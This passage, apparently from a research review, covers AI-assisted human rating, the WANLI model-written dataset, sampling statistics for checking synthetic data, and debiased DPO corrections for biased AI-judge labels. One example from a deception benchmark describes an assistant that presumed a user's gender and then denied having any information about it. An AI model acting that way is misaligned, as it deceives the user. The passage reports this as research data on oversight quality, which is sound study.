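Finally, DeepMind tuned and tested its threshold on the same sentences, while the 2026 study fitted its policies on separate items. This probably explains little of the difference, because the fact-checking gain held over a range of thresholds, and the 2026 study also gave its routers an advantage by choosing the best policy on the test items.

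### When assistance makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of assisting raters. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The interface showed them in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence, to discourage raters from defaulting to its top answer. In the other, Gemini divided the item into smaller questions, answered the ones it had high confidence in, and left the rest for the rater.

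Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But people with assistance corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

| Form of assistance | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong, unassisted | The same, assisted | Change in accuracy when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
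| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the opportunity fell from 12.7% of all items to about 7.1%. For Gemini, it fell from 13.2% to about 8.0%. Even perfect routing would have produced a much smaller gain with the assisted ratings.

One deception item shows how this can happen. A user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the assistant chose one that presumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information. The gold label is "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's list contained both answers, but two of the three people who saw it chose "not deceptive". Across the deception items, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of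 the time.

Smaller questions could also mislead people in another way. One item asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini had found the right director, but the interface showed only its answers to intermediate questions. The three raters each relied on a different intermediate answer and reached a different wrong name. On the items about cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

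The comparison is observational, so it can't establish that assistance caused the decline. Shi and colleagues recruited people for the three conditions in separate rounds and have no record of random assignment. The groups also differed in how much practice they got. On the household robot tasks, the 11 people who worked unassisted gave about 175 ratings each, while the 43 who worked with smaller questions gave about 45 each. The DeepMind study had found that practice makes a large difference.

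The table also compares people with the AI's separate answers to the same items, which were not always the suggestions the raters saw. The models could search the web when answering the factual questions, but the assistants could not. Showing people candidate answers lowered their accuracy on those questions by 26.3 points, and some of that drop may have come from the assistant's poor suggestions. An assistant that could search and showed only quotes might have done better, as DeepMind's did, but the 2026 study didn't test one.

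The decline is consistent with DeepMind's experiment, in which separate groups worked at the same time and seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts lowered people's accuracy by a similar amount on cases the AI got wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a milder effect. Showing people two candidate answers raised their accuracy on the least certain questions from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

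### From better ratings to a better policy

The DeepMind study and the 2026 safety study measured the accuracy of ratings but didn't use them to train a model, so they can't show whether a gain of one or two points would improve a policy. The pattern of the remaining errors could matter more than their number. Routing removes errors in cases where the AI judge was uncertain but leaves its confident errors, which may share a bias that a reward model can learn.

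Help from an AI can make people less useful for correcting its bias, because they may repeat its mistakes. When Gemini gave people smaller questions to answer, their overall accuracy rose by 2 points, but they corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. Their ratings look like better training data if judged only on accuracy, but they are a worse check on Gemini's labels.

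## WANLI: people reviewing data written by a model

In the fact-checking and safety studies, people rated existing text. A model can also write new training examples for people to review before training. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built the *WANLI* dataset this way, using GPT-3 and 62 crowdworkers. The dataset is meant for training classifiers rather than chatbots, and GPT-3 is long out of date, but the paper reports how many examples remained after each step and what the reviewers disagreed about.

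The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how they are related. In the crowdworkers' instructions, the example premise is that Pebbles the cat sat on the mat. This entails that Pebbles sat, contradicts the claim that Pebbles is not on the mat, and is neutral about whether Pebbles purred.

MultiNLI, an existing dataset for this task, has 393,000 examples. Crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses, and people who write many examples quickly tend to reuse a few tricks. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses from a balanced part of MultiNLI got 49.6% of the labels right. Without the premises, it should have done no better than guessing, which gets 33%.

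### How GPT-3 wrote the examples

Liu and colleagues first looked for the examples in MultiNLI that were most useful to imitate. They trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on the dataset in five passes and recorded the probability it gave the correct label after each pass. An example is ambiguous if this probability keeps changing from pass to pass. They used the most ambiguous quarter of the examples as seeds.

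For each seed, the researchers found four examples with the same label that RoBERTa represented similarly. In one seed, the premise was that each part had a 5% chance of being free of defects, and the hypothesis was that each had a 95% chance of having a defect. In a neighbouring example, a destination was less crowded in spring, autumn and winter, and therefore most crowded in summer. GPT-3 received all five examples and could imitate their reasoning without having to name the relationship. It wrote that 1% of the seats were vacant, so 99% were occupied.

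GPT-3 wrote five new examples per seed. After removing obvious failures, such as a hypothesis identical to its premise, the researchers kept the half that looked most ambiguous. RoBERTa had never trained on these examples, so they ran the five saved versions of it on each one and calculated:

ambiguity = the largest standard deviation, across the five versions, of the probability of any label

If the versions give "entailment" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.24. If the probabilities all lie between 0.95 and 0.98, it is about 0.01, and the filter will probably discard the example. In a test on MultiNLI, this estimate correlated only 0.53 with the ambiguity measured during training, so the filter was rough.

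### What the crowdworkers did

Two crowdworkers separately reviewed each example. Each could revise the text before labeling or discarding the example. Liu and colleagues dropped an example if either worker discarded it. They kept a revision only if both workers revised the example, because workers who edited freely often simplified the text and brought back the tricks found in older datasets.

| Stage | Examples |
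|---|---|
| Seeds from MultiNLI | 98,176 |
| GPT-3 output in the right format | 372,404 |
| Left after removing obvious failures | 287,241 |
| Most ambiguous half | 143,619 |
| Sent to crowdworkers | 118,724 |
| In the final dataset | 107,885 |

The automatic filters removed 61% of GPT-3's output, while human reviewers discarded only 9% of the examples they saw. Reviewers revised about 3,800 of the examples in the final dataset, or 3.54%. Most revisions fixed clumsy wording or clarified what a pronoun referred to.

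The workers contributed much more through the labels. One-third of the filtered examples were meant to be contradictions, but the workers gave that label to only 15% of the final dataset. GPT-3 often failed to write a contradiction when shown five of them, probably because it had learned from mostly coherent text. Without human review, about 12% of the dataset would have had the wrong label even if every discarded example had been a failed contradiction, and at least 18% if the discards were spread evenly.

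Human labels were not always clear-cut either. When both workers left the text unchanged, their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and with WANLI's mix of labels, 0.60 means the two workers chose the same label about 76% of the time. When the workers disagreed, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random.

A third opinion would probably not have settled many of these cases. Two of the researchers relabelled 80 disputed examples and agreed with each other on only 49%. In one disputed example, the premise was that violent crime had dropped by "almost half" and the hypothesis was that it had not dropped by half.

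### Training on a quarter of the data

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on either MultiNLI or WANLI and tested it on eight datasets from other sources. The table gives its accuracy on five of them and on MultiNLI's development set.

| Test | All of MultiNLI (393,000) | Random part of MultiNLI (103,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, pairs with misleading word overlap | 78.1% | 71.2% | 89.3% |
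| Adversarial NLI, written to fool models | 32.4% | 29.0% | 41.1% |
| Diagnostics, chosen by hand | 68.5% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| FEVER-NLI, claims checked against Wikipedia | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| NQ-NLI, based on search questions | 62.3% | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| MultiNLI's own examples | 90.3% | not reported | 80.2% |

WANLI also gave better results on the other three outside tests, although the paper gives two different scores for it on each, 10 points apart in one case. The advantage held for T5-base, a model that was not used to select the examples.

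However, the WANLI model scored 10 points lower on MultiNLI's own examples. Training on both datasets recovered nearly all of that loss but reduced accuracy on HANS from 89.3% to 82.0%. A developer who expects users to write like MultiNLI's crowdworkers should therefore not switch to WANLI alone.

Choosing ambiguous examples doesn't explain the whole gain, since training on the 103,000 most ambiguous examples from MultiNLI itself gave only 74.9% on HANS. The results show that model-written, human-labelled examples can beat entirely human-written ones. But it's unclear how much of the gain came from human review, because Liu and colleagues never trained a model on GPT-3's examples with their intended labels. Testing each part of the pipeline would have cost too much.

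Reviewing examples one at a time also can't reveal a bias in the dataset as a whole. The United States accounted for 46% of the place mentions in WANLI, compared with 26% in MultiNLI, but a crowdworker who reads a correct example about Chicago has no reason to discard it.

### Approval, sampling and editing

WANLI combined approval, where people accept or reject every item, with editing, where they repair items they would otherwise have to reject. Many recent projects rely instead on sampling, in which people check a random part of the data and use the result to judge the rest.

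*Soro* (2026) is a Tajik-language chatbot fine-tuned on 40,000 examples that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from school textbooks, Wikipedia and other sources. Native speakers checked several hundred of these examples, sampled in proportion from each subject, for factual errors, unnatural Tajik, the wrong tone and traces of the source language. Checking a sample takes far less work than approving all 40,000, but errors outside it stay in the data unless the developers act on what the reviewers find.

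The samples can be small. For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language tutoring in African languages, native speakers checked 100 random items per language. For *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025), researchers checked 500 random fine-tuning examples for correctness and reviewed all 236 examples that a program had flagged as too similar to the source textbook.

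Requiring a person to approve every example is more common for test sets, which are smaller, and rejection rates there vary widely. *Delulu* (2026) tests whether models can recognise invented code. Three experts reviewed 1,957 candidates, rejected 6 (0.3%) and edited 207 (11%). *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) tests survey writing. Six experts started with 322 tasks and kept 96, rejecting 70%.

A low rejection rate may mean that the data was good or that reviewers missed the errors. For Delulu, a program had already run every candidate and confirmed that it produced the expected result, so a low rate was likely. But the reviewers also saw which version of the code was supposed to be correct, and that made it easy to agree.

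### What a clean sample proves

Suppose native speakers check 300 random examples and find no errors. If at least 1% of the whole dataset were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct examples would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. But in a dataset of 40,000 examples, a 1% error rate would still mean 400 errors.

The general formula for the upper limit, at 95% confidence and with no errors in n items, is:

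p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 100 items the limit is about 3%. With 300 items and a single error, it rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the limit at about 1.7% instead of 1%. The items must also be independent. If GPT-3 wrote 50 examples from one misread page, those 50 may all be wrong in the same way, and a sample could easily miss them.

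Small samples are even less informative when they contain errors. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that if 5% of 100 items checked from a batch of 1,000 are wrong, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. With 200 items, it is still 2.75 points.

Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a manufacturing method for deciding whether a batch is good enough without estimating its exact error rate. Under one of their plans, people check 428 items from a batch of 1,000 and accept the batch if they find at most eight errors. A batch with 1% errors passes at least 99% of the time, and one with 3% errors fails at least 90% of the time.

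People can often stop much earlier if they check one item at a time and keep a running count. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names, in which 6.4% of sentences contain a labelling error. Checking item by item took 92 sentences on average to reach a decision, compared with 585 for the corresponding plan with a fixed sample. The difference is smaller when the true error rate is close to the limit.

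### What approval leaves behind

Approval removes errors directly, but only those that reviewers notice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are wrong and reviewers catch 60 of them. They accept the 900 correct examples and the 40 errors they missed, so 40 of the 940 accepted examples, or 4.3%, are still wrong. With an original error rate e and a catch rate c, the share that remains is:

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

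The rejection rate in this example is 6%, but the original error rate was 10% and nearly half of that remains. Someone who saw only the rejection rate might think the problem was solved.

A second reviewer can catch many of the errors the first one misses. Suppose two people each catch 60% of errors independently and, as in WANLI, the developers drop any example that either one rejects. Together the reviewers catch 84% of errors, and only 1.7% of the accepted examples are wrong. But the second review adds little if both people overlook the same kinds of error.

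People tend to find some kinds of error harder to spot than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures and planted errors in them.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Correct number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
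| Number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

To catch the third kind of error, numbers that broke the rules, reviewers had to understand the rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. If a dataset had 100 errors of each kind, reviewers would leave 18, 23 and 69 of them at these rates. Rule-breaking numbers would rise from a third of the errors to 63%. Review would remove most of the errors, but the remaining ones would be more alike, and so closer to bias than to noise.

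### Reviewers adopt the labels they see

WANLI's crowdworkers saw GPT-3's text but not the label it was meant to have. Reviewers who also see a proposed label may simply accept it, as many raters in the fact-checking and safety studies did. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how this affects a dataset whose labels depend on interpretation.

The study had 410 annotators. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 passages from community conversations in New York about Covid vaccination and chose the themes that applied from a list of 20, such as family influence or mistrust. Five people labelled each passage, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without AI suggestions, and the other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as AI-generated, or as labels already highlighted on the screen.

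| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per passage | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Annotators who saw suggestions took longer than the unaided group, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group.

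The labels changed a lot. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 passages, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found it in 19. A researcher studying why people got vaccinated would reach different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. Although neither model had improved, a developer who uses such labels as a gold set would conclude that the AI judge is nearly ready to work alone.

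Part of the shift could be a real improvement, because five people choosing from 20 themes will overlook some that apply, but Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to test this. The labels moved towards whichever model had made the suggestions, so the reviewers were no longer an independent check on that model. High agreement among them doesn't show that the labels were accurate, because all five had seen the same suggestions.

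### Rare errors are easy to miss

Apart from the influence of suggestions, reviewers are more likely to overlook an error when nearly everything they see is fine. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in airport baggage screening and radiology.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied how people label rare cases, using images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous. They first reanalysed an experiment with students. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If most people would miss a cell, adding votes makes the majority more likely to miss it.

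Their field experiment had 290 participants on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Of the unlabelled cells, 20% were cancerous. When participants gave ordinary yes-or-no answers and 20% of the known cells mixed in were also cancerous, the combined votes of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. An image classifier trained on these labels missed 24%, so most of the bias passed into the model.

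The effect probably runs in the same direction when people review a model's writing, but its measured size doesn't carry over. Judging a cell takes a glance, whereas checking an explanation of a physics problem requires reading and reasoning. The participants also made their judgments without seeing a proposed answer. A reviewer of synthetic data often sees one, and might miss more errors for both reasons. Epping and colleagues warn that the effect's strength may differ in other fields, and they tested only one task with two possible answers.

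The effect also casts doubt on the catch rates in the study by Beck and colleagues. Four of the seven figures they scored for each person were wrong, a much higher share than in most datasets that reach human reviewers. People might catch fewer than 82% of typos if only one item in 50 contained one. However, Beck and colleagues started half their annotators with three correct figures and the other half with three wrong ones, and both groups caught about as many later errors, though three items may be too few to change anyone's expectations.

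### Remedies that researchers have tested

Beck and colleagues offered half their annotators a chance of a £0.75 bonus for being in the most accurate 10%, but this had no consistent effect, possibly because the bonus was too small. Schroeder and colleagues told annotators that the suggestions came from an AI, but the annotators still adopted most of them.

Beck and colleagues also had half the annotators type in the correct number whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type marked fewer numbers as wrong, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without, and this difference disappeared in a model that allowed for age, attitudes and other factors. Having one person flag errors and another fix them would therefore suit a project where a missed error does more harm than a false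 alarm.

The choice of reviewers seemed to matter more. People who had expressed sceptical views about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who liked it, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues couldn't assign these attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the annotators had answered the survey, so hiring sceptics might not improve accuracy.

Hiding the suggestion until people have chosen a label is the most direct way to keep their judgment independent. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, the group that labeled without suggestions took no longer than the others. But neither that study nor the one by Beck and colleagues let people label first and revise after seeing the suggestion, so it remains unclear whether they would correct their own oversights or just switch to the AI's answer.

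Epping and colleagues had more success with rare errors. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and averaging these answers missed fewer cancerous cells. The averages were still too low, so the researchers used cells with known answers to correct them:

log(f / (1 − f)) = α × log(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the average probability, f is the corrected one, and the known cells determine α and β. If α and β are both 1, an average of 0.35 becomes 0.59, so a cell the group would have labeled healthy is now labeled cancerous. Epping and colleagues applied this correction first to each participant's answers and then to the group's average. After both steps, the group missed only about 9% of cancerous cells and flagged about 3% of healthy ones as cancerous. Correcting only the individual answers increased the misses. The image classifiers trained on the fully corrected labels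 also missed fewer cancerous cells.

Including images with known answers also helped. These made up a third of the images, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. When half of them showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. The equivalent for a synthetic dataset would be to mix in examples that the developers know are wrong and tell reviewers when they miss one.

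Planted errors can also be used to measure the catch rate in the formula for errors that remain after approval. Epping and colleagues recommend a separate set for measurement, with errors as rare as in the real data, because frequent planted errors change how people review. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who catches four out of five planted typos may still accept most of the examples that break a rule.

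## Debiased DPO: correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Reviewers who approve or edit examples improve only the ones they see. A small random sample of human labels can also help with the rest of a dataset, because it shows how much an AI judge's labels differ from people's on average. Developers can subtract that difference during training without knowing which labels are wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into DPO.

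### Why pooling leaves the bias in place

Suppose an AI judge has labelled 10,000 preference pairs and chosen the longer answer in 70% of them. People and the judge both label another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. On these, people choose the longer answer 305 times (61%) and the judge 355 times (71%), so the judge's rate is 10 points too high.

Adding the human labels to the training data barely reduces the judge's bias toward longer answers. The longer answer then wins 7,305 of 10,500 comparisons, or 69.6%, which is less than half a point lower than with AI labels alone. If every human label appears four times, as in RLTHF, the rate is still 68.5%. With 100,000 AI labels, the 500 human labels would hardly change the rate. Pooling reduces the bias in proportion to the share of human labels, which is small in any project that uses AI labels to save money.

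### Correcting a single rate

The 500 double-labelled pairs are more useful as a measurement of the judge's error:

corrected rate = AI rate on the 10,000 pairs − (AI rate − human rate on the 500 pairs)

This gives 70 − (71 − 61) = 60%. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. The human labels alone would have given 61%, but the judge chose the longer answer slightly more often in the sample than in the other 10,000 pairs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few more good long answers than usual. The method adjusts for this by lowering the estimate one percentage point.

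How much this helps depends on how often the two labels conflict. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance, which in simpler notation is:

variance = p(1 − p) / N + (d − b²) / n

Here p is the judge's rate, N the number of pairs with only an AI label, n the number with both labels, d the share of those on which the labels conflict, and b the judge's bias. Suppose the labels conflict on 60 of the 500 pairs, or 12%. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000 + (0.12 − 0.01) / 500, or about 0.00024, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. For the 500 human labels alone, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 500, or 0.00048, and the standard error is 2.2 points. Doubling the number of human labels would also halve the variance, so the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 1,000 human labels.

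This advantage disappears with more conflicts. At 30%, the standard error is 2.5 points, larger than with the human labels alone. The correction still gives the right answer on average, but adds more noise than the AI labels remove.

A weight λ on the AI labels prevents most of this loss:

corrected rate = human rate on the 500 pairs + λ × (AI rate on the 10,000 pairs − AI rate on the 500 pairs)

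A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. The table shows the results of Chen and colleagues' formulas for the example.

| Conflicting labels | Plain correction is worth | Best λ | With the best λ, worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,000 human labels | 0.77 | 1,100 human labels |
| 24% | 500 human labels | 0.50 | 650 human labels |
| 30% | 400 human labels | 0.36 | 570 human labels |

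Developers have to estimate λ from the data, which is difficult with a tiny human sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than ordinary statistics when there were very few labels. Its software requires at least 15 human-labelled items.

Chen and colleagues also examined an older correction from medical testing, which separately estimates how often the judge is right when people choose the longer answer and when they choose the shorter one. The method then adjusts the judge's rate by dividing by the sum of these two figures minus 1. For a weak judge this divisor is small, so the division magnifies sampling errors. Chen and colleagues prove that the subtraction method has lower variance in large samples.

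### The same subtraction inside DPO

Xia and colleagues' method, debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO), applies the subtraction to the training loss:

corrected loss = average loss with AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The first average covers the pairs with only AI labels, and the second covers the double-labelled pairs. The loss for each pair is the ordinary DPO loss. The weight w is 1 if both sets of answers come from the same model.

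If the two labels agree, the difference in the second average is zero, so only conflicts contribute to it. Suppose the judge preferred the outdated Zuma answer and a person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Let z be the policy's implied score gap in favour of the Ramaphosa answer. The loss is −log σ(−z) with the AI label and −log σ(z) with the human label, and the first minus the second is z. If z is 0.2, the two losses are 0.798 and 0.598. Because DDPO subtracts this difference, a larger z lowers the total loss, and training pushes the policy towards the answer the person chose.

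The correction also affects pairs that no person has seen, because the policy uses the same parameters for all pairs. In the length example, the judge chose the longer answer on 55 pairs where people preferred the shorter one, and the shorter answer on 5 pairs where people preferred the longer one. Correcting the 55 pairs pushes the policy towards shorter answers, while correcting the 5 pushes it towards longer ones. At the start of training, when the policy has no preference yet, their net effect cancels the judge's 10-point bias towards length.

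In ordinary DPO, a pair's gradient with respect to z fades once the policy has learned the pair. The correction's gradient stays the same however large z becomes, so a flexible policy could memorise the few double-labelled pairs where the human and AI labels conflict, which is a reason to stop training early.

The sample that people label must also be random. RLTHF selects pairs that the judge probably got wrong, so the difference measured on them would greatly exaggerate the judge's average error. The judge also must not have learned from the double-labelled pairs. If Skywork had measured its judges on the gold pairs in their prompts, the judges would have looked more accurate than they were.

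### When the answers come from different models

A company might use published human comparisons to save money. The answers in them probably come from a different model than the company's, so the judge's errors on them may be different too. For example, a judge that overrates length does little harm on a set of short answers.

DDPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that resemble the AI-labelled data:

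w = (probability of answer A under the new model / under the old model) × (the same ratio for answer B)

If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write answer A and 1.5 times as likely to write answer B, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 1.5 = 3. This weight adjusts for differences in the answers but not in the prompts.

The ratios can become extreme for long answers. If the new model gives each word piece a probability just 5% higher than the old model does, the ratio for 100 word pieces is about 130, and for two such answers w is about 17,000. A single pair could then dominate the correction. When the old model is unavailable, developers also have to estimate its probabilities. Developers can avoid both problems by labelling a random sample of their own pairs, as Xia and colleagues did in their tests of DDPO on existing datasets. Those tests therefore don't measure how well the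 weights work.

### What the main bound implies

Xia and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much average reward the trained policy loses compared with the best possible one. Apart from a constant, it is:

1/(βε) × [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights) ]

- √(v/N) comes from the limited number of AI-labelled pairs, N. The constant v measures how flexible the policy is. Four times as many AI labels halve this term.
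- √(vν/n) comes from the limited number of double-labelled pairs, n. The rate at which the judge disagrees with people is ν, so a better judge reduces the number of human labels needed.
- √ν × (error in the weights) disappears if both sets of answers come from the same model.
- 1/(βε) multiplies everything. A small β makes training unstable, and ε is a lower limit on the probabilities and weights involved.

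The bound shows which quantities matter but is too loose to predict a result. The starting model gives any particular 100-word answer an extremely small probability, so ε is close to zero and the bound is enormous. In the length example, the plain correction was worse than using the human labels alone at 30% disagreement, although the second term seems to imply that even a poor judge makes human labels more useful, since ν is never above 1.

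### DIPO: correcting the win rate

DPO assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices. If people always prefer one answer to another, training can keep pushing the scores apart, as it can with hard labels, despite the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's, and trains the policy to raise that win rate. It doesn't use scores. During training, both models write new answers and the AI judge compares them. DIPO then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs, as in the calculation that turned 70% into 60%. The policy's answers soon differ from the ones people compared, so DIPO always needs weights, and it limits how large they can become.

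In theory, DIPO is more robust. The judge's error and the error in the weights affect its regret bound only through their product, so if either is close to zero, the other does little harm. Errors of 0.2 and 0.3, for example, would contribute 0.06. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) had already used a similar estimator. With large samples and a good enough judge, DIPO's estimate of the win rate also has the lowest variance that any regular method can achieve. However, the policy has to generate new answers throughout training, which takes far more computing time.

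### Tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue

Xia and colleagues started with preference pairs whose labels they treated as true. To simulate an AI judge, they flipped 40% of the labels at random. They then gave a random 20% of the pairs their true label as well, so those pairs had both a true label and a simulated AI label.

In the sentiment test, a language model with 125 million parameters had to write positive continuations of film reviews. A classifier compared the results with those of the same model after SFT. For summaries and dialogue, GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model against reference answers. Temperature controls how random the model's word choice is.

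| Win rate | Before DPO | Pooled labels | DDPO | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | 30.2% | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 49.5% | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |

DDPO closed about three-quarters of the gap between pooled and true labels on sentiment, and 90% or more on the other tasks.

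DIPO gained less than DDPO, despite its better theory. On sentiment, it raised the win rate from 79.9% to 87.4%, compared with 96.4% for true labels. On summaries at low temperature, it raised the rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, while a simpler offline method with no correction reached 73.1%. Adding a second estimate based only on the human labels brought DIPO to 77.6%, which suggests that the original version gave those labels too little weight. DIPO was trained for only one pass through the data to save computing time, so the comparison with DDPO isn't quite fair.

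### The simulated judge made random errors

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because DDPO is meant to correct bias, and the simulated judge's errors are random flips that don't systematically favor length, flattery or anything else.

Random flips weaken the signal. If people prefer one kind of answer 90% of the time, the flipped labels favour it only 58% of the time, and the score gap that fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.3. A policy trained on these labels learns the right preferences too weakly. DDPO restores their strength, but a much simpler method could do the same. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) adjusts the reward model's loss for noise with a single parameter.

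Real judges can be wrong just as often but in a consistent direction. When Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of responses to isolate features such as length and flattery, the preference models they tested disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

Xia and colleagues also ran a more realistic test of DDPO, on dialogue. The small model Qwen3-1.7B was the AI judge, and the larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of the pairs, so the labels conflicted almost as often as in the main tests, but the errors came from a real model instead of being random. At low temperature, the win rate was 72.3% with pooled labels, 79.1% with DDPO and 83.7% with all of the larger model's labels. DDPO therefore closed about 60% of the gap between pooled labels and the larger model's labels, compared with 92% when the errors were random. Qwen3-30B also scored the finished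 policies, so the test measures how well DDPO trains a policy to match one model's preferences.

Other experiments also used models in place of human labelers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels for sentiment, and all the DIPO tests used model labels. In one of them, Qwen3-30B supplied the flawed AI labels and another model supplied the "human" ones. Only DDPO's main tests on summaries and dialogue used labels from people, and those came from existing datasets, as in the RLTHF experiments.

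The experiments' biggest omission is a policy trained only on the human-labelled 20% of the data. When 40% of labels conflict, the plain correction gives a worse estimate of a single rate than the human labels alone. Training a policy is more complicated, but DDPO could also have done worse than training on the human labels alone. The experiments show that DDPO beats pooling, but not whether the AI labels were worth using.

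### A fairer comparison, with images

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of correction to train image generators and included the missing baseline. They took 5,000 pairs of images from each of two datasets, FiFA and HPDv2. In each set, they kept the human labels for 1,250 pairs and used a Qwen vision-language model to label the other 3,750. On a separate sample, this model agreed with people on about 80% of pairs.

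The scores below come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. SD1.5 and SDXL are two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| Dataset and generator | 1,250 human labels | Pooled | Corrected | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
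| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

The corrected labels did better than the human labels alone in all four cases, though only slightly on HPDv2, where even four times as many human labels made little difference. On FiFA with SD1.5, pooling the human and AI labels was worse than using the human labels alone.

The gains may not come from information in the AI labels. Pham and colleagues also took labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time. That is no better than chance, so its labels can't add information about people's preferences. Yet on FiFA with SD1.5, the corrected version scored 21.90, well above the 21.76 from human labels alone. The improvement may be due to chance or to the way the correction amplifies human labels. When people label a quarter of the pairs, every difference between a human label and an AI label counts four times.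 With SDXL, the CLIP labels added nothing, as one would expect.

Pham and colleagues then held the number of human-labelled pairs at about 1,200 and increased the number of AI-labelled ones. With pooling, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, as the judge's errors outweighed the human labels. With the correction, the score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, so extra AI labels no longer lowered it but hardly raised it either.

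### Leaving some of the bias in

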